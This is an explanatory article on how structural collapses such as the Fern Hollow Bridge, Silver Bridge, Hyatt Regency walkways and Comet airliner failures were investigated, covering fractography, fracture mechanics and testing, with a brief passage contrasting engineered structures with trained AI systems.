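# How structural collapses are investigated, how public inquiries learn from them, and what this means for diagnosing AI failures

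## What does it take to find the cause of a failure?

Forensic structural engineers study why bridges, buildings and other structures fail. They examine wreckage, drawings, maintenance records and witnesses' accounts, work out which part gave way first, and often have to defend their conclusions in court. After the worst collapses, governments may also set up public inquiries, some of which have changed the rules for engineering design. People now ask why artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail too, but the behaviour of these systems comes from training, and there is no drawing to check it against.

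The collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. At about 6:37 a.m. on January 28, 2022, in the dark and in light snow, the bridge fell about 100 feet into the park below. A bus and four other vehicles fell with it, and another car drove off the end. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had to examine a 447-foot wreck in which some of the debris covered the pieces investigators most needed to see. The bridge had stood since 1973 on four slanting steel legs, two towards each end, and any of them could have failed first. The bus weighed 43,820 pounds, well under the posted limit of 52,000. The president was due in the city that day, so sabotage was worth checking, but FBI agents and police found no evidence of it.

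NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) begins its reconstruction with video from two outward-facing cameras on the bus. The rear-facing camera showed the south railing starting to sink at the west end while the forward camera still showed the east end intact. Within two seconds the west end had dropped off its abutment, the support at the end of a bridge, and about half a second later the east end began to fall. In the wreckage, the east end had slid about 75 feet from its abutment, much farther than the west end had moved, as expected if the west end fell first and dragged the rest after it. Of the two western legs, the northwest one was relatively intact, but the southwest one had folded to a right angle near its foot, beside the transverse tie plate, a steel strip that tied the leg's two outer faces together. The plate was designed to be 0.75 inches thick, but over much of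 it about an eighth of that thickness remained.

### Loads, strength and two kinds of cause

A load is a force on a structure. Dead load is the weight of the structure itself and of anything permanently attached to it; live load is mostly traffic. Strength is what a part can carry before it breaks or buckles. When load exceeds strength the part fails, so an investigator has two quantities to establish, and STRUCTURE magazine, in an article on forensic practice, treats establishing them as the main task of the calculations. For a plate that something is pulling apart, the arithmetic is short:

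stress = F / A

Here F is the pull and A is the area of the plate's cross-section. The plate tears when the stress exceeds the steel's tensile strength. If A falls to an eighth of its original value, the same pull produces eight times the stress, even when the remaining steel is as strong as new. A real leg is more complicated because neighbouring parts take up some of the load as one part weakens, so the NTSB needed a computer model.

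The immediate cause of a failure is the physical event that began it. At the Fern Hollow Bridge, this was the tie plate giving way. The root cause is the earlier decision, condition or process that made the event possible and that a remedy should change. In one finding, NTSB attributed the collapse to corrosion of the tie plate and the leg around it. In another, it attributed the corrosion to the City of Pittsburgh, which owned the bridge and had failed to act on repair recommendations that inspectors repeated from 2005 to 2021. Clogged drains had sent water down the legs, where it collected with debris. The bridge was made of weathering steel, which forms a dense, protective layer of rust only if it can dry out between wettings, and the steel at the foot of the legs could not. NTSB board member Michael Graham said the cause was neglected maintenance and not an act of God, according to TribLive's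 *NTSB final report on Fern Hollow collapse rips inspections, oversight*.

How far back to trace a root cause is partly a matter of judgment. Inspectors working under contract to the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) had not cleaned off the rust before measuring. Their plans did not mark the legs as fracture-critical, the label for steel parts in tension whose loss would probably bring down some or all of a bridge. A 2014 calculation of the safe load assumed 3 inches of asphalt when the real layer was nearly twice as thick, and it contained two other errors. NTSB concluded that a correct calculation would have required the city to close the bridge, and that a correct label would probably have put a seven-day deadline on the repairs. Someone could therefore have prevented the collapse at several points. NTSB named the city's inaction as the probable cause and listed the rest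 as contributing factors. That ranking seems reasonable because the city, as owner, had the duty to repair the bridge, but physical evidence alone could not have established it.

A design code is a set of rules, legally binding or professionally expected, that a structure's design must satisfy. It specifies, for example, the loads a designer must assume. If a structure met its code, had no other fault and still fell, the collapse is evidence against the code. The Fern Hollow collapse was not, because the bridge as designed could carry its loads. NTSB therefore directed its recommendations at inspection manuals, training and record-keeping.

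Forensic engineering gets its name from its connection to the law. The *Standard Guide to Forensic Engineering* (2018), from the standards body ASTM International, defines it as the use of engineering in matters that relate, or might relate, to the legal system. *Functions and Responsibilities of the Forensic Engineer*, a chapter from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), applies the term to everything from investigating the failure to taking part in the lawsuits that often follow.

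### Three conditions

We call a failure legible if someone can work out its cause from what it leaves behind. The failure must leave a trace, and a known law must connect that trace to a cause. Investigators must also be able to test the suspected cause by restoring or removing it and seeing whether the failure returns or stops.

Fern Hollow met all of these conditions, the last least directly. The trace was the corroded plate and the folded leg. The laws were the mechanics of a plate in tension and the known behaviour of weathering steel in standing water. Engineers ran the test on a finite element model, a computer model that approximates a structure as many small, simple pieces and calculates how they act together. With the thicknesses on the design plans, the modelled bridge carried that morning's traffic, even with the asphalt doubled. When engineers added the measured corrosion, the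 modelled bridge broke at the tie plate of the southwest leg.

A model is a weaker test than a second bridge because its results depend on the numbers engineers put in. PennDOT, whose oversight NTSB later criticised, had also commissioned the original version of the model. But NTSB itself extended the model, and the result agreed with the video and the wreckage, which were independent of it. Investigators also visited the Chapel Road Bridge in West Virginia, a similar frame in the same kind of steel, designed by the same engineer and dating from 1972. Its drains looked recently cleaned, the steel in its corrosion-prone spots had a protective coating, and an inspector described its condition as fair. A single bridge that nobody chose as an experiment is weak evidence, but its condition is what one would expect if the design was sound.

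Removing the three conditions one at a time shows why each is needed. Suppose a flat roof collapses overnight after heavy snow, and rain washes the snow off before an engineer arrives. The mechanics are well understood, and a laboratory could load a copy of the roof until it broke, but neither would show how much snow was on the roof. Without knowing that, the engineer can't tell whether an unforeseen overload brought the roof down or bad design or construction made it fail under a modest load. This is why STRUCTURE magazine gives snow as its example of evidence that engineers must document immediately. Sometimes it is unclear whether an incident even happened. ASTM's *Standard Guide to Forensic Engineering* (2025) allows that some incidents may count only as alleged because there is no objective proof. Evidence was also missing at Fern Hollow, though less of it. Investigators could measure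 the asphalt, which was 5.5 to 6.625 inches thick near the western legs, but the city's paving records were so poor that NTSB could not determine how long the excess had been there.

Now suppose the roof has glued timber joints, the glue is a new product, and the joints fail after ten winters. The broken faces survive, with a powdery film along the glue line. The manufacturer can also make and break as many fresh joints as it likes. But if nobody knows how this glue ages, investigators can't tell whether the film came from damp, heat, or a bad mix on the day of assembly. Breaking fresh joints doesn't help either, because nobody knows how an hour in a testing machine relates to ten years in a roof.

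The last case is a hillside that slides onto a road in a storm. Investigators can examine the scar, and they know from soil mechanics how water pressure between the grains lets a slope slip. The road's owner had let a drain block up, so they need to determine whether the blocked drain caused the slide or the storm would have brought the hill down anyway. The direct test would be to put the same hill through the same storm with the drain clear, but the hill no longer exists. Engineers can model it, but they will argue about what the ground was like inside, and each side may have a model that fits the scar.

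Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Years of testing can establish an unknown law of how a material behaves, as they could for the glue, and investigators can often use a model or a scaled copy in place of the original structure. Lost evidence usually can't be recovered, so investigations begin by preserving what remains.

### The order of work

Professional guides divide an investigation into slightly different steps. ASCE's *Guidelines for Failure Investigation* lists five: planning and coordination, data collection, development of a testing protocol, analysis and interpretation, and presentation of opinions and conclusions. In practice, investigators preserve the site, record it, form rival hypotheses, eliminate those the evidence rules out, test the rest, and report.

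Investigators first find safe routes through the debris and shore up whatever might still fall, then preserve perishable evidence. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Collection and Preservation of Information and Physical Items* (2023) tells them to plan for the ways evidence can disappear, including damage from the recovery work itself. Each item gets a unique identifier, a label and a log entry, so that a piece of steel in a laboratory remains traceable to the accident. Engineers should also keep samples of parts that did not fail. At Fern Hollow, investigators could compare the broken tie plate with the one on the southeast leg, which had also corroded, but less. The NTSB warned in an early statement, quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *The National Transportation Safety Board Outlines Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2022), that recovering the evidence would be a lengthy process.

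Investigators photograph and measure the wreckage. At Fern Hollow, they cleaned the bridge's lower legs and scanned them with lasers to map how much steel remained. Investigators also collect drawings, calculations, inspection reports and correspondence, and they interview witnesses early, while memories are fresh. Interviews can reveal causes that are not visible in the wreckage. An engineer who had led inspections of the bridge told investigators that he had urged the city to clean the drains and that nothing had happened. He also said the plans did not mark the legs as fracture-critical because the analysis had treated them as purely in compression. The Federal Highway Administration later found that parts of the legs, including the tie plates, were in tension.

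Investigators should then form several hypotheses. STRUCTURE magazine warns that experienced engineers may assume a new failure is the same as one they investigated earlier, and so ignore other explanations. At Fern Hollow, the possible causes included the choice of steel, the design, substandard plates, bad welds, the extra asphalt and corrosion.

Elimination is hard because an old structure has many real defects, most of them harmless. Some of the bridge's steel plates were weaker than required, but by 4% at most, and all of those were in the long horizontal girders, away from where the collapse began. The welds at the tops of the legs differed from the drawings, and some had cracks containing old rust, so they had cracked before the bridge fell. An investigator could easily have blamed these welds, but the cracks were not near the starting point, and in the model the faulty welds had only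 a minor effect on the bridge's capacity. Investigators also had to separate the breaks that began the collapse from the many that the fall caused, which they did largely by examining the broken steel.

Investigators then test the explanations that remain. It helps if the parties to a dispute agree on a testing protocol beforehand, because a destructive test uses up the sample. When a quantity is uncertain, engineers run the calculation with its lowest and highest plausible values to see whether the conclusion changes. Sometimes two causes remain because both contributed. The asphalt and the corrosion each reduced what the Fern Hollow Bridge could carry, and the model showed that the corrosion mattered far more.

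The report sets out the structure, the field and laboratory work, the calculations, the conclusions and the recommendations, so that other engineers can check the reasoning. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Engineering Expert Reports* (2024) lists courts, attorneys and insurance adjusters among its likely users, which suggests that they read such reports too. NTSB adopted 19 findings on Fern Hollow, along with 11 new recommendations, on February 21, 2024, a little over two years after the collapse.

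### Who investigates

Public investigations of collapses take three main forms. A court of inquiry is a temporary body that establishes the facts of one accident, usually with power to call witnesses. One sat after Scotland's Tay Bridge fell in 1879. A royal commission is also temporary, but the Crown appoints it and its remit is often wider than a single accident. After a railway bridge over the River Dee failed in 1847, a royal commission examined the use of iron in railway structures generally. A standing investigation board, such as the NTSB, is permanent. It investigates accidents as they occur, recommends changes, and can follow up on its recommendations. In May 2023, while still investigating the Fern Hollow collapse, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Highway Administration develop a process for following up inspection findings on weathering-steel bridges. The agency acted, and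 the NTSB had closed the recommendation by the time of its final report.

### Systems without drawings

A learned system is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions its makers wrote out. Most current ones are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of simple calculations. Numbers called weights govern these calculations, and a large system has billions of them. The weights typically start out close to random. A training program then repeatedly runs the system on examples or tasks, scores each output against a target or a reward, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that should improve the score. Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the size of the network, but not the individual weights, and they usually cannot say what any one weight is for. The Fern Hollow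 investigators could compare a scan of the tie plate with a plan that gave its thickness as 0.75 inches. The developer of a learned system has an exact copy of every weight, and may have a transcript of what the system did, but has no plan that gives the value any weight should have.

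## What can investigators read from the wreckage?

The Fern Hollow investigators could tell the first breaks from the later ones because steel breaks in a few distinct ways, and each leaves a different texture on the fracture surface, the face where a part broke. Engineers call the study of these surfaces fractography. An experienced engineer can do some of it at the site, but the finer marks are visible only under a microscope after careful cleaning.

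### How steel breaks

Ductile tearing happens after stress passes the steel's yield strength, the point at which it starts to deform permanently. The metal stretches and thins, and tiny holes open inside it, usually around specks of impurity. The holes grow and join until the part tears. The torn surface is rough and dull, and the steel beside it is bent or narrowed. Nearby paint cracks and flakes because it cannot stretch as far as the metal. The break often slopes near the faces of a plate, forming what metallurgists call a shear lip.

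In brittle cleavage, the crystals in the steel split along flat internal planes with almost no stretching, leaving a flat surface and a part that keeps its shape. The crack can cross a thick part in a fraction of a second. Cold, sudden loading and sharp notches all make cleavage more likely because they give the metal less chance to yield. In a plate, the surface often carries V-shaped ridges called chevrons, which point back to where the crack began. They form because the crack runs slightly ahead in the middle of the plate and lags near the faces, which curves its front. Neighbouring parts of the front travel at slightly different levels, and where they join they leave a small step at right angles to the front. These steps spread outwards from the middle as the crack advances, so the point of each V faces the origin.

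On other shapes the ridges may fan out from the starting point. Caltrans, California's transportation department, found ridges like this on a broken eyebar from the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. An eyebar is a flat steel bar with a hole at each end for a pin. The ridges led to a sharp corner left over from manufacturing on the edge of the bar, where a fatigue crack had started.

Fatigue is the growth of a crack under repeated loads, each too small to break the part alone. Each load opens and blunts the tip of the crack, and each unloading closes and sharpens it. The tip moves forward a tiny distance every time and can leave a fine ridge, called a striation, which is visible only under an electron microscope. Beach marks are much larger curved bands, visible to the naked eye, that spread from the crack's origin. They form when the loading or the surroundings change, for example when a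 machine stands idle and the exposed crack discolours. A single band may contain thousands of striations. Eventually the remaining steel can't carry the load and tears or cleaves, so a part broken by fatigue usually has a smooth area where the crack grew slowly and a rough area where the part finally broke.

Corrosion can also make a crack grow. In stress corrosion cracking, a steady pull and a corrosive environment together extend a crack that neither would extend alone. These cracks often start at rust pits, then wander and branch. They tend to contain oxide because they stay open for a long time. When the load also rises and falls, engineers call it corrosion fatigue, which can be hard to tell apart from stress corrosion cracking.

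Investigators can sometimes rule out a cause because the marks it would leave are missing. When a girder fractured on a 48-year-old bridge over the Mississippi, fatigue from decades of traffic was an obvious suspect. Engineers found no sign of fatigue growth and traced the fracture to cracks in a repair weld, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication*.

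### Dating a fatigue crack

Within the middle range of crack growth, one striation usually corresponds to one load. An investigator can therefore estimate how many loads it took to grow the crack by measuring the spacing of the striations at several depths and dividing each stretch by its spacing:

N = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + d₃/s₃

N is the number of loads, each d is the length of a stretch of the crack, and each s is the striation spacing in that stretch. As an invented example, suppose a crack grew 10 mm before the part broke. The striations are 0.0002 mm apart over the first 2 mm, 0.0005 mm apart over the next 3 mm and 0.001 mm apart over the last 5 mm. Then N is 10,000 + 6,000 + 5,000 = 21,000 loads. If about 20 lorries a day were heavy enough to advance the crack, it grew for 1,050 days, a little under three years. An inspector might have seen it six months before the collapse but could not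 have seen it ten years before.

The striation count is usually more reliable than the date estimated from it. If only ten lorries a day were heavy enough to extend the crack, the same crack would have taken almost six years to grow. The estimate also leaves out the time before the crack began to grow, which can be most of the part's life. Rust can remove the striations altogether.

### The Silver Bridge eyebar

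The Silver Bridge carried a highway over the Ohio River between Point Pleasant, West Virginia, and Kanauga, Ohio. Its deck hung from two steel chains instead of cables. Each link was a pair of side-by-side eyebars, joined to the next link by a pin through the eyes. The bridge fell at about 5 p.m. on December 15, 1967, killing 46 people. According to the NTSB's *Collapse of U.S. 35 Highway Bridge*, the 700-foot centre span, both side spans and the towers came down within about a minute. A UNC Charlotte teaching case explains that the towers toppled once a chain broke because they stood on rockers.

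John Bennett, a metallurgist at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, visited the site five weeks later. He picked out one fracture, through the eye of eyebar 330 on the Ohio side. The wreck had many other flat, brittle breaks, because cold steel can cleave when it hits the ground or when neighbouring parts fail, but Bennett noticed that the two sides of this eye had broken differently. The eye is a ring around the pin, and it has to break in two places before the bar can come free.

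Bennett's *Metallurgical Examination and Mechanical Tests of Material from the Point Pleasant* describes how the bar broke on each side of the hole. Below the hole, the steel had broken almost exactly in one plane, and the paint was intact to within about a sixteenth of an inch of the break. Above the hole, the bar had thinned and bent, the paint had flaked, and the crack had forked after crossing about two-thirds of the steel. Bennett reasoned that the lower side had broken first, under loads too small to deform it noticeably, and that the whole load then fell on the upper side, which bent and tore. He could think of no way for this to happen after the chain had failed elsewhere, and called the break "almost unquestionably the primary fracture in the collapse".

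The NTSB found the same order of events. After eyebar 330 came away, its partner slipped off the pin and the chain separated. In its interim report of October 4, 1968, quoted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Silver Bridge Failure 1967 (aka Point Pleasant Bridge)*, the agency stated that the fracture was essential to the collapse but that its cause was still unknown.

Marks on the lower fracture pointed to a spot at the edge of the hole, about a tenth of an inch from one face of the bar. As Bennett's team cleaned the surface with bristle brushes and a mild solution, the red rust came away more easily from a small area near that spot, exposing a dark grey oxide that stuck firmly. Grey oxide normally forms where little air and moisture can reach the steel, as inside a narrow crack, while loose red rust forms in the open. The dark area therefore marked a crack that had existed for some time before the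 bridge fell. It extended about 0.11 inches into the steel, and there was a smaller one beside it.

Bennett then cut up the steel near the break and found many more cracks. A fast-growing crack breaks the part almost at once and relieves the stress around it, so a group of cracks side by side with oxide on their walls must have grown slowly. An electron microprobe, which identifies the elements in a tiny spot, showed iron in the material filling a crack but no significant manganese, silicon or sulphur. Impurities from steelmaking would have contained those elements, so the filling was rust that formed after the steel cracked.

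All the cracks lay in a heavily corroded part of the hole, and they branched and followed irregular paths. Bennett concluded that stress corrosion had caused them, arguing that fatigue cracks would probably have been straighter. He acknowledged finding no earlier report of stress corrosion in steel of this composition and heat treatment, and he relied partly on the cracks' resemblance to those in gas pipelines and ammonia tanks. The NTSB blamed stress corrosion and corrosion fatigue acting together. The difference between these explanations mattered little to the finding that a slowly growing crack had started the collapse. But stress corrosion leaves no striations to count, so investigators could date the crack only to some time in the bridge's 40-year life.

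### Why so small a crack was enough

The crack took up almost none of the steel's cross-section. *Metallurgical Aspects of the Failure of the Point Pleasant Bridge* (Bennett and Mindlin, 1973) gives the crack's depth as an eighth of an inch and the cross-section of the lower side of the eye as 16 square inches. A semicircular crack of that depth covers about 0.025 square inches, less than 0.2% of the total. If stress were only force divided by area, it would have risen by about the same percentage, and the bar would have held.

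A crack is far more dangerous than this because stress concentrates at its tip. Fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks spread, describes the concentration with one relation:

K = Yσ√(πa)

- K is the stress intensity factor, which measures how severe the stress is around the tip.
- σ is the stress the steel would carry at that place if it had no crack.
- a is the depth of a crack that starts at a surface, or half the length of one buried inside.
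- Y is a number without units that corrects for the shape of the crack and the part. It is about 1.12 for a shallow crack along a whole edge and about 0.7 for a shallow semicircular one.

The crack runs when K reaches a critical value, the fracture toughness of the steel, written K_c. Engineers measure it by loading samples that already contain a crack. An investigator who knows the toughness and has measured the old crack can then work out the stress at the moment of failure:

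σ = K_c / (Y√(πa))

Tests by the National Bureau of Standards, described in a second part of the same report, showed that the Silver Bridge steel had very little toughness. In these Charpy tests, a swinging hammer breaks a small notched sample and the machine measures the energy this takes. At 32 °F, close to the temperature at the time of the collapse, the samples absorbed only about 2 to 4 foot-pounds, compared with more than 20 at 250 °F. But the steel was strong, so a buyer who tested only for strength would have had no reason to reject it. The bureau estimated that a whole bar would yield at about 80 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch), above the 75 ksi that it understood the original specification to require.

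A Charpy test doesn't give K_c directly, as the bureau itself warned. Taking 40 ksi√in as a rough value for this steel near freezing, with a crack an eighth of an inch deep and roughly semicircular:

σ = 40 / (0.7 × √(3.14 × 0.125)) ≈ 91 ksi

That is slightly above the yield strength of the steel's outer layers, which is about 85 ksi. It seems high for a bridge in ordinary use because σ here is the stress at the edge of the hole, where stress concentrates, rather than the average over the bar. Bennett had suggested on other grounds that metal there might have yielded. The result is approximate because the relation assumes that most of the steel around the crack has not yielded.

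The result also depends on the crack's depth. Bennett found signs of a fast-running crack only from about 0.6 inches down, and he could not tell how the crack had grown from an eighth of an inch to that depth. Putting 0.6 inches into the same equation gives about 42 ksi, less than half the figure for an eighth of an inch. Bennett and Mindlin later concluded that the eighth-inch flaw was sufficient, given the high local stress and the poor toughness.

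The relation also shows how much tougher steel would have helped. At a given stress, the crack depth a part can withstand rises with the square of the steel's toughness, so steel three times as tough could have tolerated a crack about nine times as deep, or more than an inch. Inspectors would have had a much larger crack to look for and probably more years to find it.

Inspectors had almost no chance of finding the crack, which lay on the inside surface of the eye, facing the pin. According to the NTSB, nobody could have detected it by any inspection method known at the time without taking apart the joint, which was holding up the bridge. Inspectors also had no reason to look, since in 1927 nobody knew that such steel could suffer stress corrosion or corrosion fatigue in ordinary country air. The collapse led to national bridge inspection standards, but even a more diligent inspector with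 the tools of 1967 would have missed this crack.

Why this particular eye cracked is less certain. In *Point Pleasant Bridge Collapse Mechanism Analyzed*, Dicker (1971) blamed an extreme concentration of stress caused by friction between the bar and the pin. The Open University, in its teaching material, describes eyebar 330 as defective, with unusually high stress locked in from manufacture, and adds that water could pool at the bottom of the eye. Bennett, by contrast, found nothing that made this bar much more prone to failure than others with a similar history. The bureau's tests of hardness, strength and impact would not have measured locked-in stress, so Bennett's finding may conflict less with the Open University's account than it seems to. Whether the bar was unusual mattered a great deal to owners of similar bridges.

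### Spare parts, bent parts and paper

The surviving eyebars helped investigators judge how widely the hazard extended. The bureau tested the other end of the broken bar and a second bar from the same chain, and found that the steel was much the same. It also cleaned the eye of eyebar 330's partner at the same joint and found one small crack. These findings fit a hazard common to the design better than a single bad bar, but one crack from the same joint is weak evidence about the rest of the bridge.

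A nearly identical bridge stood upriver at St. Marys, West Virginia. Bennett warned that unless some condition was unique to the broken bar, one had to assume that other bars with a similar history might contain cracks. Officials had closed the St. Marys bridge immediately after the collapse, and its suspension spans were taken down in 1971, according to Sutphin in the West Virginia Encyclopedia. *Examination of Bridge Eyebars* concludes that bridges built before about 1920, when makers began to heat-treat eyebars for strength, are less likely to fail from an undetectable crack. It reports that bars from other bridges were tougher in tests, and that a corrosive environment did little to speed up cracks in them.

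Bent parts show the direction of a force. In the wreck of the Silver Bridge, investigators found broken rivets in a joint where a hanger met the truss. The National Bureau of Standards reported that the rivets had narrowed beside the break and that their shanks leaned in what was probably the direction of the load. It found no earlier cracks and no corrosion that could have contributed, so the rivets had most likely broken from overload. Under the microscope, however, the metal where each break began had cleaved, because the rivets' outer layer had lost carbon and was more likely to split than stretch. Someone who examined only that spot might have concluded that the rivets were brittle.

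Engineers reassembled the wreckage on the ground to study it as a whole, as investigators do after air crashes. Crews spread the steel over a 25-acre site two miles downstream, with a gravel road between the chains representing the deck. The layout measured about 300 by 1,500 feet, and *Reassembly of Point Pleasant Bridge* (Wiles and Nishanian, 1970) describes how the team worked out where the pieces belonged. Many pieces had several near-identical counterparts, so the team measured each one and compared its plates and rows of rivets with drawings of the bridge as built. Drip marks in the paint could show which side had faced up. To check whether two broken ends belonged together, the team traced their outlines, compared photographs or took a plaster cast.

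They also photographed the layout from a platform 30 feet above it and took 476 close-ups of the fractures, so that engineers could re-examine the evidence after the steel was gone. Engineers still argue over the Tay Bridge collapse using photographs of its broken iron lugs.

The positions of the breaks matter most when many parts have broken. After the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, investigators found 16 fractured gusset plates, the flat plates that tie beams together, at eight joints in the centre span, according to ENR's *NTSB Finds Fractured Gussets in I-35 Span*. These breaks narrowed down where the collapse could have begun, and investigators compared the damage at those places to work out the order in which the plates broke. For the Point Pleasant collapse, Scheffey and Cayes (1974) broke a scale model of the joint, and the damage closely matched the wreck.

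### How evidence disappears

Rescue comes first, and it damages evidence. At Point Pleasant, crews had to recover bodies and reopen the river to shipping, so they cut some members with torches and broke others off. Divers worked in darkness and could identify the steel only by feel. A cut end shows nothing about the collapse, and the cutting may have destroyed a fracture that would have helped explain it. The engineers therefore marked both the flame cuts and the natural breaks on their drawings.

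Storage caused further damage. The painted labels from the salvage wore off, and the team had to number every piece again. Grass grew around the steel, heavy members sank into the soft ground, and the fractures rusted, which made them harder to match. In a few places the team never found out which of several diagonals belonged there. A thin layer of rust can cover or eat away striations while leaving the overall shape of the break intact.

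Laboratory work also destroys evidence. Bennett's team wire-brushed the faces of the eye, where only large features mattered, but cleaned the fracture surfaces with a solution that barely attacks steel. The bureau had planned to etch whole eyes in hot acid to show how the metal had flowed during forging. It first tried this on an eye from an unbroken bar, which it left in the acid for nearly four hours. It learned very little and cancelled the rest. It also changed its plan for cutting up the broken eye, to preserve more of the hole's surface.

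Scrapping is worse than any of these because it can't be undone. Melted steel has no fracture surface, and a scrapyard that mixes pieces from different spans destroys the record of where each one came from. Accidental loss can be just as complete. The first salvage at Point Pleasant missed several critical pieces, including the outer part of the broken eye, which crews had to go back and search for. Only that part clearly showed the larger old crack. On the matching face of the other piece, battering after the break had destroyed the larger dark area and left only the smaller one. Without the extra search, investigators would still have known that a crack came first, but they would have had a poorer measurement of its size for any calculation. Crews also dredged the river three times for the pin that had run through the eye, but never found it. The pin was the obvious place to look for signs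 of the friction that Dicker blamed.

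## How do tests confirm a suspected cause?

Wreckage can show which part broke first without showing that the suspected cause was enough to break it. Bennett could point to the old crack in eyebar 330, but only tests of the steel showed that such a small crack could matter. Investigators often also break a copy of the failed part. If a copy with the suspected defect fails in the same way under the load that was present, the defect was enough to cause the failure. If a second copy without the defect survives that load, the original would probably have survived without it too.

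### Why a copy can stand for the original

Two beams with the same steel, dimensions and welds fail at nearly the same load, so breaking one in a laboratory shows roughly what the other could carry. Engineers can check that the steel is the same by cutting samples from the wreck and measuring their strength and chemistry. They can't easily reproduce an old beam's rust and fatigue cracks in a new one, so they also test surviving parts of the structure itself, as David Kirkaldy did with ironwork from the Tay Bridge. However, the fall may have damaged those parts.

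Investigators can precisely measure the load on a copy of the failed part in a testing machine, but they usually have to estimate the load on the original because that load is gone by the time they investigate. If the copy breaks at ten tons, that explains the collapse only if the original was carrying about ten tons. They weigh debris, count people or vehicles, and look up wind records, and any error in these estimates carries over into the conclusion.

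Full-size copies are expensive, so engineers often use scale models, as they did for the failed columns of the Quebec Bridge. Suppose a model is a tenth as long, wide and deep as the original and uses the same steel. Its cross-section is a hundredth as large, so a hundredth of the force produces the same stress. But its volume and weight are a thousandth of the original's, so its own weight stresses it only a tenth as much. A small model of a heavy bridge will therefore seem too strong unless engineers hang extra weight on it.

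Cracks also behave differently in small models. Stress intensity rises with the square root of a crack's depth, so at the same stress, a crack a tenth as deep has about 32% of the stress intensity. The model may therefore stretch where the real part would snap. Similarly, a thick concrete slab tends to fail in shear at a lower stress than a thin one. Engineers who suspect either kind of failure need to test at or near full size.

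Even a full-size specimen can mislead if it differs from the original in a way that nobody thought important. This happened to the makers of the Comet airliner, and the problem was discovered only after two crashes.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of July 17, 1981, the suspended second- and fourth-floor walkways of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into its crowded atrium. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reported 113 dead and 186 injured, but the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* gives a later count of 114 dead. The hotel had been open for about a year. The second-floor walkway had hung directly below the fourth-floor one. A third-floor walkway, which hung separately from the roof, stayed up.

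Three box beams ran across the underside of each walkway, each made of two 8-inch steel channels welded edge to edge into a hollow box. Near each end, a steel rod passed through the beam, and the beam rested on a nut and washer on the rod. On the city-approved drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The steel fabricator's shop drawings replaced each rod with two. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from the fourth-floor beam and held up the second-floor beam.

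Let W be the load that one walkway puts on one rod. The forces are then:

| Where the load acts | Continuous rod, as approved | Two rods, as built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nut under the second-floor beam | W | W |
| Nut under the fourth-floor beam | W | 2W |
| Rod above the fourth floor | 2W | 2W |

A continuous rod carries the second-floor walkway's load past the fourth-floor beam. With two rods, that load passes into the beam, so the nut under it has to hold up both walkways. The change is easy to overlook because the load on the upper rod and the roof stays the same.

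Lawsuits had already begun, and a court order at first limited the bureau's team to looking, photographing and measuring. Later orders allowed them to weigh sections of the walkways and cut out samples. The walkways were about 8% heavier than the drawings implied. Witnesses disagreed about how many people had been on them, so the team used footage that a television crew had shot in the atrium minutes before the collapse, and estimated that there were 63 people on the two walkways.

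The 63 people on the walkways that evening weighed about 9,500 pounds in total, assuming 150 pounds each. The design criteria called for a crowd load of 100 pounds per square foot, or about 175,000 pounds over two walkways, each roughly 117 feet long and 7.5 feet wide. The crowd's weight was therefore only about a twentieth of what the design was supposed to allow for.

To find out what the connections could carry, the bureau built copies, some as short lengths of box beam and some as whole beams, and loaded them in the laboratory. It varied the welding to see how much it mattered. It also tested a box beam from the debris. From these results it could predict the strength of each fourth-floor connection and compare it with the load.

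The most heavily loaded connection was carrying only 31% of the ultimate capacity expected of one designed to the Kansas City Building Code. Since the walkway fell, the connection's real capacity cannot have been much more than that. A continuous rod would have halved the load on the nut, and so halved the capacity expected under the code. The same connection would then have had about 0.31 / 0.5 = 62% of the expected capacity, close to the bureau's own figure of about 60%. The connection was thus inadequate even as first drawn, but it would have held that evening's load. On the bureau's evidence, the walkway would not have fallen that evening if the rods had not been changed.

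The tests also explain how the walkways lasted a year. The bureau concluded that from the day they were built, they could barely hold their own weight and had almost no capacity left to carry people. It ruled out poor steel and poor workmanship as significant causes.

The tests could not show which connection failed first, because all those on the fourth floor were weak enough to have done so. The bureau instead relied on the bent steel, which suggested that the failure began at the east end of the middle beam. No test could show why the new arrangement passed review. The shop drawings carried the review stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect, but the city could not obtain the original design calculations for the bureau.

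### The Comet in the water tank

The Comet was the first jet airliner in passenger service. Its cabin held air at up to 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, about 50% more than was usual at the time. A Comet broke up near Elba on January 10, 1954, killing all 35 people aboard, and British Overseas Airways Corporation suspended its Comet passenger services. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which set airworthiness rules, decided that fire was the most likely cause. The board's chairman wrote that the resulting modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Comets went back into service on March 23. On April 8 another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

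The committee had considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains why the manufacturer, de Havilland, had trusted the cabin. The company had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi in the skin near the window corners, less than half of the roughly 65,000 psi the alloy could bear. It had also tested sections of cabin to twice the working pressure. In 1953, when engineers were starting to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, it pressurised a front section 18,000 times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. At that time, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights.

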